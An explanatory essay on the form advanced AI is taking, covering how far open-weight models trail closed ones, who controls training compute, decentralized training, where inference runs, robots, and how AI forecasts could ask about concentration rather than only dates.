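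In the theory, people who only want to use AI catch up much sooner than those who want to train it. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model falls ninefold a year, so each year a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large. Training a model that much larger takes about 81 times the compute, but training compute at the frontier grows only 14-fold a year. A user with a fixed budget can therefore soon run the best model available, and can't get anything better. The researchers' data up to early 2025 roughly fit this. On a test of general knowledge, the best model costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best at any price. By contrast, the gap between small and large models, which they used as a rough proxy for training budgets, looked constant or even growing.

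### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka made one of the most recent measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), he counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. He uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which keeps one scale over time.

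Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so a forecaster who quotes the lag only on release days will make open-weight models look less far behind than they usually are.

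Raschka's figures show no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. A forum post also called *How far behind are open models?* used 17 other tests and found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, when Raschka's figures show a relatively large gap. The post put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

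The lag also varies by subject, as the estimates collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show.

| Ability | Estimate published | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

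How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is progressing, which is also why a six-month lead can be trivial or decisive. The four-month lag in May amounted to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

On some measures there was hardly any lag. When Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026) remarks in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so highly against the frontier. Access was not especially cheap, since Moonshot charged the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol, which supports Tabarrok's point about falling prices. The model has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi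 K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The weights are free to download, but running them takes a great deal of memory, so the release mainly helps organizations with powerful hardware.

### Models that developers keep back

All these lags are between open-weight models and publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company finishes a model six months before selling it, a follower that seems three months behind is nine months behind.

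Because Claude Mythos Preview was able to hack software, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations in April 2026, for use in securing their own systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but found less evidence of a practical gain in finding them. The restriction gave defenders a head start, but the public soon got access to the same general level of ability. On 9 June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

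By November anyone could download a model with a higher general score than Fable 5. The gap between restricted release and open weights was about seven months, though a general score is a poor measure of hacking ability, where open-weight models have been further behind. Open-weight models can already hack well enough to be a problem. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack.

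Restricted release therefore seems to delay the spread of advanced capability by months rather than years, at least when several companies are close in capability. A company with a much longer lead could hold a model back for longer, and outsiders might not know about it. They also couldn't distil the model without access to query it.

### A few companies, a government project or many developers?

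The forecast that a few private companies will develop the leading models has held up best so far. In March 2026, four American companies were within 25 points of each other in ratings based on people comparing two models' answers, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Anthropic led with 1,503, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's only about 61 per cent of the time.

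The company with the most hardware hasn't always had the best model, either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, yet Anthropic led those ratings a few months later and had the top score on Raschka's scale in December 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so there may be room for newcomers. But a newcomer would have to outbid the current users of that compute, and OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

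Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected private control to end. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he forecast that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It could do this without nationalizing the companies outright, perhaps by bringing them into a joint venture, much as it works with defence contractors, and moving the core researchers to a secure site. He thought the government would step in because start-ups could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies or be trusted to control it.

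Aschenbrenner's date has not passed, so his forecast is still open. In December 2026 private companies were still developing the leading models, paying for their own compute and selling the results to the public. Anthropic itself decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. Aschenbrenner also expected open-weight developers to find it much harder to compete once the leading companies stopped publishing their methods. The companies did stop, but the best open-weight models are still only months behind the models on sale. This makes it less plausible that a government project could control the technology by taking over a handful of companies. If the US government had taken over every American developer in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have remained on servers around the world, and Moonshot could have kept improving it.

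The third forecast, of many developers, is partly right. According to Interconnects, the closed-model market has four substantial suppliers and the open-weight market is far more crowded, but users concentrate on a few open-weight models. In Barnett's terms, open weights have spread hosting much further than development, since thousands of firms can run Kimi K3.1 Pro but very few could have trained it.

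Those firms therefore depend on a handful of developers continuing to release their models' weights. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it withheld those of Qwen3-Max in 2025. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and again withheld the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. A developer that is behind gains users and reputation by giving its model away, and has little to lose. Once it can charge frontier prices, it has more reason to stop. If Moonshot and Amazon also withheld their weights, everyone could keep the models they had already downloaded, but without new releases the lag would grow by a day every day.

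## Where AI runs: data centres, personal devices and robots

Few of the firms that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro could have trained it, partly because training works best with many chips in one place. The chips must constantly exchange results. Inference splits into separate requests, so many small sites can share the work, and a small enough model can run on a laptop. Forecasts that AI will be "central" or "local" should therefore specify whether they refer to training or inference.

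### Why training favours one large site

In the usual training method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and reads a different part of a batch of text. The group works out how to adjust every parameter so that the model would have predicted that part better. The groups then average their adjustments, apply the average to every copy and start on the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update one another several times a second, so a slow connection would leave them idle most of the time.

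Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training took about 235,000 updates. Suppose each participant has to send and receive a 32-bit number for every parameter at 60 megabits a second. One update then takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days,

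and the whole run takes about 5,000 years.

In *DiLoCo*, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes. This cuts the traffic between sites 500-fold with only a small loss of performance. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight harms performance as much as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same harm, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one data centre to train an equally good model.

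Other methods make each exchange smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that combined both approaches and was, as of March 2026, the largest conducted over the internet. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced the data sent for every 4,096 numbers from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Participants recorded what they left out and added most of it to the next round, so small adjustments still counted once they had built up. With about 20 participants, each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of training.

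### How far training over the internet can go

Participants did not need permission to join the Covenant-72B training run. Software tested whether each contribution improved the model, rejected bad ones and rewarded the rest. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. The finished model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023, though it was trained on little more than half as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with Llama's 65.6, and 80.6 per cent on a test of common sense, compared with Llama's 84.3.

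However, each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data-centre hardware, so people could not take part with their laptops. The run also used very little compute by the standards of the leading companies. It took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, according to the common rule of thumb of multiplying parameters by tokens by six (6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion).

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) |
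|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, over the internet, 2024 | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet, 2026 | 5 × 10²³ |
| Possible in 100 days on a network the size of Folding@home | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, in a data centre, 2025 | roughly 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Possible on a network that cost as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Folding@home is a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, and the table uses its peak figure. Epoch AI used Folding@home and Bitcoin to judge how large a training network could become, and concluded that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Training runs over the internet have been growing about 20-fold a year, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade.

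The upper end of that range looks optimistic. Bitcoin's specialized machines are useless for almost anything else, so their owners have little reason not to mine. Owners of AI chips can rent them to a company like Anthropic, so a decentralized project would have to offer them as much. The lower end, 30 times today's size, requires no more participation than Folding@home has already attracted, but it would leave training over the internet well behind Grok 4, which is already more than a year old.

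"Decentralized training" can also mean that a single large company spreads a training run over several of its own data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes from community projects. A company would do this because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity at once. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a feasible 10-gigawatt run at a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Even with the run spread over many sites, one company would still develop and control the model.

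### The largest sites and their owners

Analysts measure AI hardware in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. By this measure, the largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 946 megawatts of power for its computers and a cost of $35.8 billion. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has less computing capacity but more power, at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

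*Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the record for AI compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The biggest sites also hold a growing share of the world's AI compute. In December 2025 the leading site had less than 2 per cent of the total. Colossus 2 now has about 5 per cent as much compute as the whole world had in March 2026, though the world total has presumably grown since then.

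Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the chips that SpaceXAI owns at Colossus 2. Barnett argued that a host like Amazon leaves control to its customers because it couldn't use all the machines itself. SpaceXAI makes its own models and competes with Anthropic, so it has more use for its machines than most hosts would.

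China's largest sites are much smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. They counted cooling units on satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the top of that range is about 13 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

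Electricity doesn't explain the difference. Horinger uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), so Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. Cottier and Bye note that China has plenty of energy but that US export controls have left Huawei behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China could still combine several sites in one training run, so the size of a country's largest site is only a rough measure of the largest model it can train.

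### What decides where inference happens

A model will run on a device only if its weights fit in memory:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 32 billion parameters at 2 bytes each needs 64 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit. Rounding each parameter to 1 byte reduces the model to 32 gigabytes, which fills the card and leaves no room for the conversation. At half a byte per parameter, the model needs 16 gigabytes and fits comfortably, though rounding makes it slightly worse. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion parameters need 1,500 gigabytes, the memory of 47 such cards.

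Speed depends on *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. To produce each token, the chip has to read all the weights that the model uses for it. The RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so it can run the 16-gigabyte model at no more than about 110 tokens a second. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. That makes them faster, but the whole model still has to be in memory.)

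Data centres have their main cost advantage because many users can share each reading of a model's weights. When 40 people send requests at once, a chip can read the weights once to produce the next token for all 40. Each person waits about as long as they would alone, but the cost of the reading per person falls to a fortieth. This works until the chip runs short of arithmetic capacity or of memory for the conversations. A card at home reads the same weights for one person and then sits idle for most of the day. Data centres would have this advantage even if both chips gave the same computing power per dollar, so it does not depend on Grosch's law and is closer to Insull's advantage over the isolated plant.

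Sharing also saves energy, and energy matters most on small devices. An RTX 5090 graphics card can draw 575 watts, enough to empty a typical phone battery in about a minute and a half. Phones therefore run much smaller models on chips that use much less power.

Running AI on the device avoids network delay, but for most uses this is only a slight advantage. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds about 10 milliseconds to each exchange. That is too short to notice in a conversation and doesn't matter to an agent that works for an hour. Losing the connection is a bigger problem. A car on a motorway travels about 60 metres during a two-second outage, so the system that steers it has to be on board.

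Privacy is a better reason to run a model at home. A lawyer can have a local model read a client's documents without sending them to another company. The owner also gains some control, because no supplier can change or withdraw the model. But a local model protects privacy less when it acts as an agent that books flights and answers email, because other companies see much of the information anyway.

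### How long frontier performance takes to reach a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam in December 2024, and about seven months later EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74 per cent. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer.

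Epoch AI has not published a newer figure for home computers, but other evidence shows that progress continued. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Between May 2024 and May 2026, its score on Artificial Analysis's main index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Better models and heavier rounding produced almost all of the gain. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 40 on the index isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The laptop also has four times the memory of the gaming card, so its result isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's estimate.

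The lag for a single card may have grown. Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, then among the largest open-weight models, in roughly 18 months. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so the card would trail the frontier by nearly two years. Osman runs a company that promotes local AI, and so has little reason to be pessimistic about it. But this is one person's forecast, and it may set a higher standard than Epoch AI's tests.

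A two-year lag would matter little for tidying up a letter, and small models already handle most everyday questions. The lag would matter more for finding flaws in a company's software, because attackers might be using a better model.

### Personal agents in distant data centres

The personal agents that companies launched in 2026 each serve an individual user but are hosted centrally. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

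Each user has what amounts to a private assistant, but it runs on the servers of the company that provides it. A phone used to direct the assistant is much like the home terminals predicted in the 1960s, except that the phone could run a weaker agent by itself.

Central hosting suits this kind of agent because the agent can keep working when the phone is off and can use a model far too large for any phone. Long tasks also produce a lot of text, which makes sharing the hardware more valuable. Data centres are also becoming better suited to running agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity, because newer chips have better memory and faster connections.

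The computer utility looked just as sensible in 1970, so these agents might still move onto personal devices. A small model might become good enough for errands, as the personal computer became good enough for letters and accounts. People might also object to one company reading all their email and knowing everything they buy, although they already keep their email on such companies' servers and few have moved it to their own machines. A mixture seems more likely, with the device handling simple or private requests and sending the rest to a data centre. A forecaster would then have to decide whether to count requests or computation, because most requests could stay on the phone while most of the computation happened in data centres.

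### Will advanced AI come in bodies?

So far advanced AI has come mainly as software. Muse gained more than twice as many users in six weeks as there were industrial robots in the world. In *World Robotics 2025*, the International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, and factories installed 542,000 that year. Most of these robots repeat programmed movements and have little to do with advanced AI.

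Manufacturing accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI could put 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem by starting more copies of a program, but 10,000 robots need motors, sensors and batteries, and then maintenance. Training data for robots is also scarcer. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable record existed of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a cup. Robots can practise in simulation, but simulated objects don't slip and bend exactly as real ones do. Robots' mistakes are also more serious because they can injure people, for example by falling on a child, whereas a programmer can undo an agent's bad edit to a file.

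AI's understanding of physical tasks is improving faster than these obstacles are disappearing. Epoch AI found that the best score on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. A model that scores well could identify which panel is the wrong way round, but a robot would also have to turn the panel over without scratching it.

If capable robots become common, they will probably divide their computing between the body and a data centre. A robot has to control its balance and grip within milliseconds, even when the connection fails, so that computing has to happen on board. Planning the day's work is less urgent, so a larger model in a data centre can do it. Power is another reason to divide the work. If a humanoid robot carried a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, a single RTX 5090 graphics card running at full power would drain it in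 about three and a half hours, even if the robot stayed still.

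## Whether AI forecasts ask about form, and how they could

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), published by the RAND Corporation, presented experts' forecasts of science and technology up to fifty years ahead. The study used the *Delphi* method, in which experts fill in questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Eighty-two people took part, in six panels on subjects such as automation, space travel and weapons. The participants first suggested possible developments. Gordon and Helmer narrowed these to a list, then mostly asked when each item would happen. The median answers were a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test in 1990.

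The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Asking the wrong questions*, points out that the automation panel often got the order of developments wrong. It expected automatic doctors and household robots by 1990, but thought that faxing newspapers to people's homes might take until 2020. He also found no general-purpose computing, internet or mobile phones on the list. In his view, people facing a fundamental change in technology "make predictions about the wrong things". The panel predicted when a separate machine would arrive for each job, but the important development was one kind of machine that could do all the jobs.

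His other example is a 1990 report on the future of the telephone network. Its forecasters correctly expected people to have home computers connected to a network that carried data across borders. They predicted many more international telephone calls because they assumed the data would travel as calls, whereas today calls travel over the internet.

At least one of RAND's experts seems to have come closer than Evans allows. The second automation questionnaire apparently included personal "pocket size" high-speed computers and a permanent phone number for each individual, but neither is among the 25 items in the final results. Gordon and Helmer explain that they dropped some questions that seemed relatively unimportant and drew widely differing answers. They also regretted not giving people with unusual opinions more chance to defend them. If the pocket computer was dropped for this reason,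 its absence is due more to a method that favoured items the experts could agree on than to a lack of imagination.

Another item originally described computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. At least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer then changed the item to a machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150, and the middle half of the answers narrowed to between 1984 and 2000. The new question was much clearer, but it was about a test score rather than the place of machines in the world. They admitted to the related mistake of asking for a specific date when the event was "inherently a matter of gradual development".

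### What prominent AI forecasts ask

Many of the best-known AI forecasts are also mainly about when something will happen. The forecasts discussed here aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each kind of question is.

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the large surveys of AI researchers that produced the 2047 median. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and doesn't specify how many machines there are or who owns them. AI Impacts also asks researchers how worried they are about, for example, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. That is close to a question about form, but a researcher can be very worried about an outcome they think is unlikely.

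Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. Its rules require a single unified system and specifically exclude a set of specialized programs joined together to pass the tests, so a patchwork AGI would not count, however capable it was.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much computation. Her calculation is for one large model, and she allowed spending on a single training run to rise to as much as 1 per cent of the largest national economy. Very few organizations could ever spend that much, so a forecaster who accepts her date also assumes a good deal about the form AI will take.

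The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, accurate forecasters and members of the public about every month. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. The definition requires a "commercially available AI system" that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

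*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and others, 2025) is a scenario with dates, but it also describes form in detail. One American company leads and runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its best model, while China brings its own developers together at one giant site. By contrast, the recent forecasts of two DeepMind founders are mainly dates. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two or three years. Shane Legg gives a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026.

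| Forecast | Asks for or gives a date? | Asks about or describes form? | Form it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Yes | Only indirectly, through worries | "Machines", with no number or owner |
| Metaculus AGI question | Yes | No | One unified system, publicly announced |
| Cotra, 2020 | Yes | Only the size and cost of training | One large model |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI question | Yes | No, though other questions touch on it | One system on sale to customers |
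| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes, in detail | Stated openly |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Yes | No | One system |
| Legg, November 2026 | Yes | No | Not stated |

An assumption about form can change the date a forecaster gives. Suppose two members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both expect a company to build AGI in 2032. One expects the company to sell it at once, so she answers 2032. The other expects a government to keep it secret for three years, so he answers 2035. They disagree only about who will be allowed to use it, but a reader of the results would think they disagreed about how fast AI was improving.

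A forecast can also come true without giving much information about the form AI takes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the same panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents did so within a year of the paper's release. Even a panellist who had been certain of this had no reason to consider whether the solver would be one agent or ten thousand, or whether anyone outside the company could use it.

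### Forecasts that do describe form

Some researchers have asked about form directly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that 46 per cent expected only a few actors to have this ability, while 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organizations. Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group expects bigger models to keep getting better, which would keep development expensive, and that the second expects new methods or chips to make frontier models smaller and cheaper.

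The two groups may disagree less than the percentages suggest. Because training gets cheaper, an expert thinking of today's best models might choose "dozens", while one thinking of the best models of 2035 might choose "a few". The survey also counts how many experts chose each answer, not how probable they thought it was. If 54 per cent of experts think diffusion is slightly more likely than concentration, the group is close to undecided.

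Scenarios give a fuller picture of the form AI might take. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forum post from August 2021, describes AI's development year by year. For 2023, he imagined general models that handled images as well as text, had about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, fits this description well and cost over $100 million to train. He also expected people to combine language models into teams, and to have AI assistants by 2026. This was a good forecast of form, made before any company had released a chatbot like ChatGPT.

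He did worse on what AI would do to the internet. He expected propaganda and censorship to split it into separate territories by about now, including one for the Western left and one for the Western right, and this hasn't happened. At least one of his dates was also too late. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the better human players in 2022.

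Marking the whole story right or wrong would be unfair. If a scenario makes 20 independent claims and each has an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. Scorers should therefore mark each claim separately, and preferably mark claims about form separately from their dates. Kokotajlo didn't give a probability for each claim, so readers can count his successes but can't tell whether he was more confident about the assistants than about the divided internet.

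Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, made a numerical forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). He expected a model that was better than people at programming and hacking, and perhaps at mathematics. Its developer would have enough hardware to run copies that could do about 1.8 million years of human work in a few months and share what they learned. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run already had something of this form, more than three years before the forecast's date of 2030. Its ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of work. That is far below Steinhardt's figure, but it was for a single project.

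The British Government Office for Science also considered form in 2023, when it published five scenarios for AI in 2030. It based them partly on different assumptions about who would own and have access to the technology and how widely people would use it. In one, called "AI Wild West", many actors misuse moderately capable systems. The office did not assign probabilities to the scenarios because it intended them for testing policies, not as predictions. A minister could use them to check whether a law would work in all five futures, but nobody will be able to score them as forecasts in 2030.

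In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a broader forecast about form. They expect AI to remain a tool, like electricity and the internet, with effects that take decades to arrive. They object that both utopian and dystopian accounts treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title divide the process into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as language models. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a coding assistant. Next, early users begin to make simple apps of their own. Finally, people adapt, for example by coming to expect software made for each individual. A forecaster can use these stages to ask more precise questions, because a few companies might control the method while millions of people decide what to do with the product.

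Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on how AI spreads through society, so one new model can hardly confirm or refute it. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call it "strange" that interest in their view rose after GPT-5 disappointed people. By the same reasoning, the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute the forecast, though they make it harder to think of AI as a fairly ordinary tool. Ten million people opened accounts with Meta's agent in six weeks, but this is limited evidence of fast diffusion, because opening an account takes a few minutes and reorganizing a hospital around AI may take years. A forecast about decades is very hard to test, so theirs would be more useful if they said what they expect to see by, say, 2030.

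Several AI forecasters have carefully described the form AI might take, so the charge that they neglect it is only partly fair. Forecasts that give probabilities for different forms, in terms clear enough to score later, are much harder to find.

### Are dates a better thing to forecast?

One reason to ask for dates is that they are easier to resolve than questions about form. People could argue for years about whether AI had become "concentrated". This reason is strong for questions such as when a model will reach a given score on a given test, but weaker for AGI, because people may be unable to agree on whether it has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute settles that question by a vote of its panel. Even clear questions can get imprecise answers. On average, the middle half of the RAND answers spanned about as many years as remained until the event, so the range for an event thirty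 years off would be about thirty years.

A more serious defence of not forecasting form is that it depends on choices nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future. If governments and companies can still decide whether AI is concentrated, a forecast might seem to be a guess about politics, and publishing it might change the result.

Gordon and Helmer dealt with the second problem in 1964. Let x be the probability that forecasters publish, and f(x) the probability of the event once people have read the forecast. The forecast is consistent if

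f(x) = x.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that three or fewer companies will develop all the frontier models in 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast. Suppose also that a forecast of concentration alarms legislators, so that every 10 points in the published figure lowers the true probability by 5. Then

f(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x.

If the forecasters publish 80 per cent, the probability falls to 40 per cent and they are wrong, but if they publish 53 per cent, it falls to 53 per cent and they are right. A consistent forecast therefore exists even when people react to it. In practice, though, nobody knows how the probability depends on the published forecast, and legislators rarely respond so neatly.

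Dates depend on choices too. RAND's weapons panel gave one set of dates assuming that military research would continue as before, and another assuming a crash programme. For more than half the weapons, the panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait. The experts also agreed more closely when they knew which policy to assume. When Gordon and Helmer asked for a single date and left the policy open, the forecasts became about 30 per cent less precise at the median. Surveys can therefore still ask about form, even though it depends on choices, by telling forecasters which choice to assume.

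### How to ask about form

A forecasting question about the form AI takes needs a quantity, a date and a rule for measuring the quantity. "Will open-weight models catch up?" has none of these. A better version is "On 31 December 2028, how many days will have passed since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of general ability?" This measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and it excludes models that companies keep private.

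Some organizations already ask questions like this. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, has examined whether an open-weight model will overtake closed models on broad indices of ability. The annual State of AI Report publishes predictions and grades them the following year. One is that a Chinese model will take first place on LMArena, a ranking based on people's comparisons of models' answers. Such a prediction is easy to check, but it could come true without much change in who controls AI, since a Chinese model might lead by only two points for a week.

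In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from late 2025, the median expert expected data centres of at least 100 megawatts to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That total could be 920 sites of 100 megawatts or 92 sites of one gigawatt. Also asking how many gigawatts the five largest owners will have would reveal much more about the form AI takes.

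The panel also forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave an even chance of this by the end of 2032. This question is about how people will organize AI, specifically whether a handful of people can run a huge business mostly through AI systems. But such companies might all rent their AI from one supplier, so there could be many of them even if hosting were very concentrated.

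Counting frontier developers is harder than it looks, because the count depends on who qualifies. Forecasters could include every developer whose best model is within six months of the leader's. They could also weight developers by size, using a measure that economists apply to markets. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the developers' shares of the compute used for frontier training, the effective number of developers is

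N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …).

Four developers with 25 per cent each give an N of 4. If one has 85 per cent and the other three have 5 per cent each, N is about 1.4, which describes that industry much better than "four developers" does. The shares are hard to get because companies rarely publish them, so outsiders have to rely on estimates.

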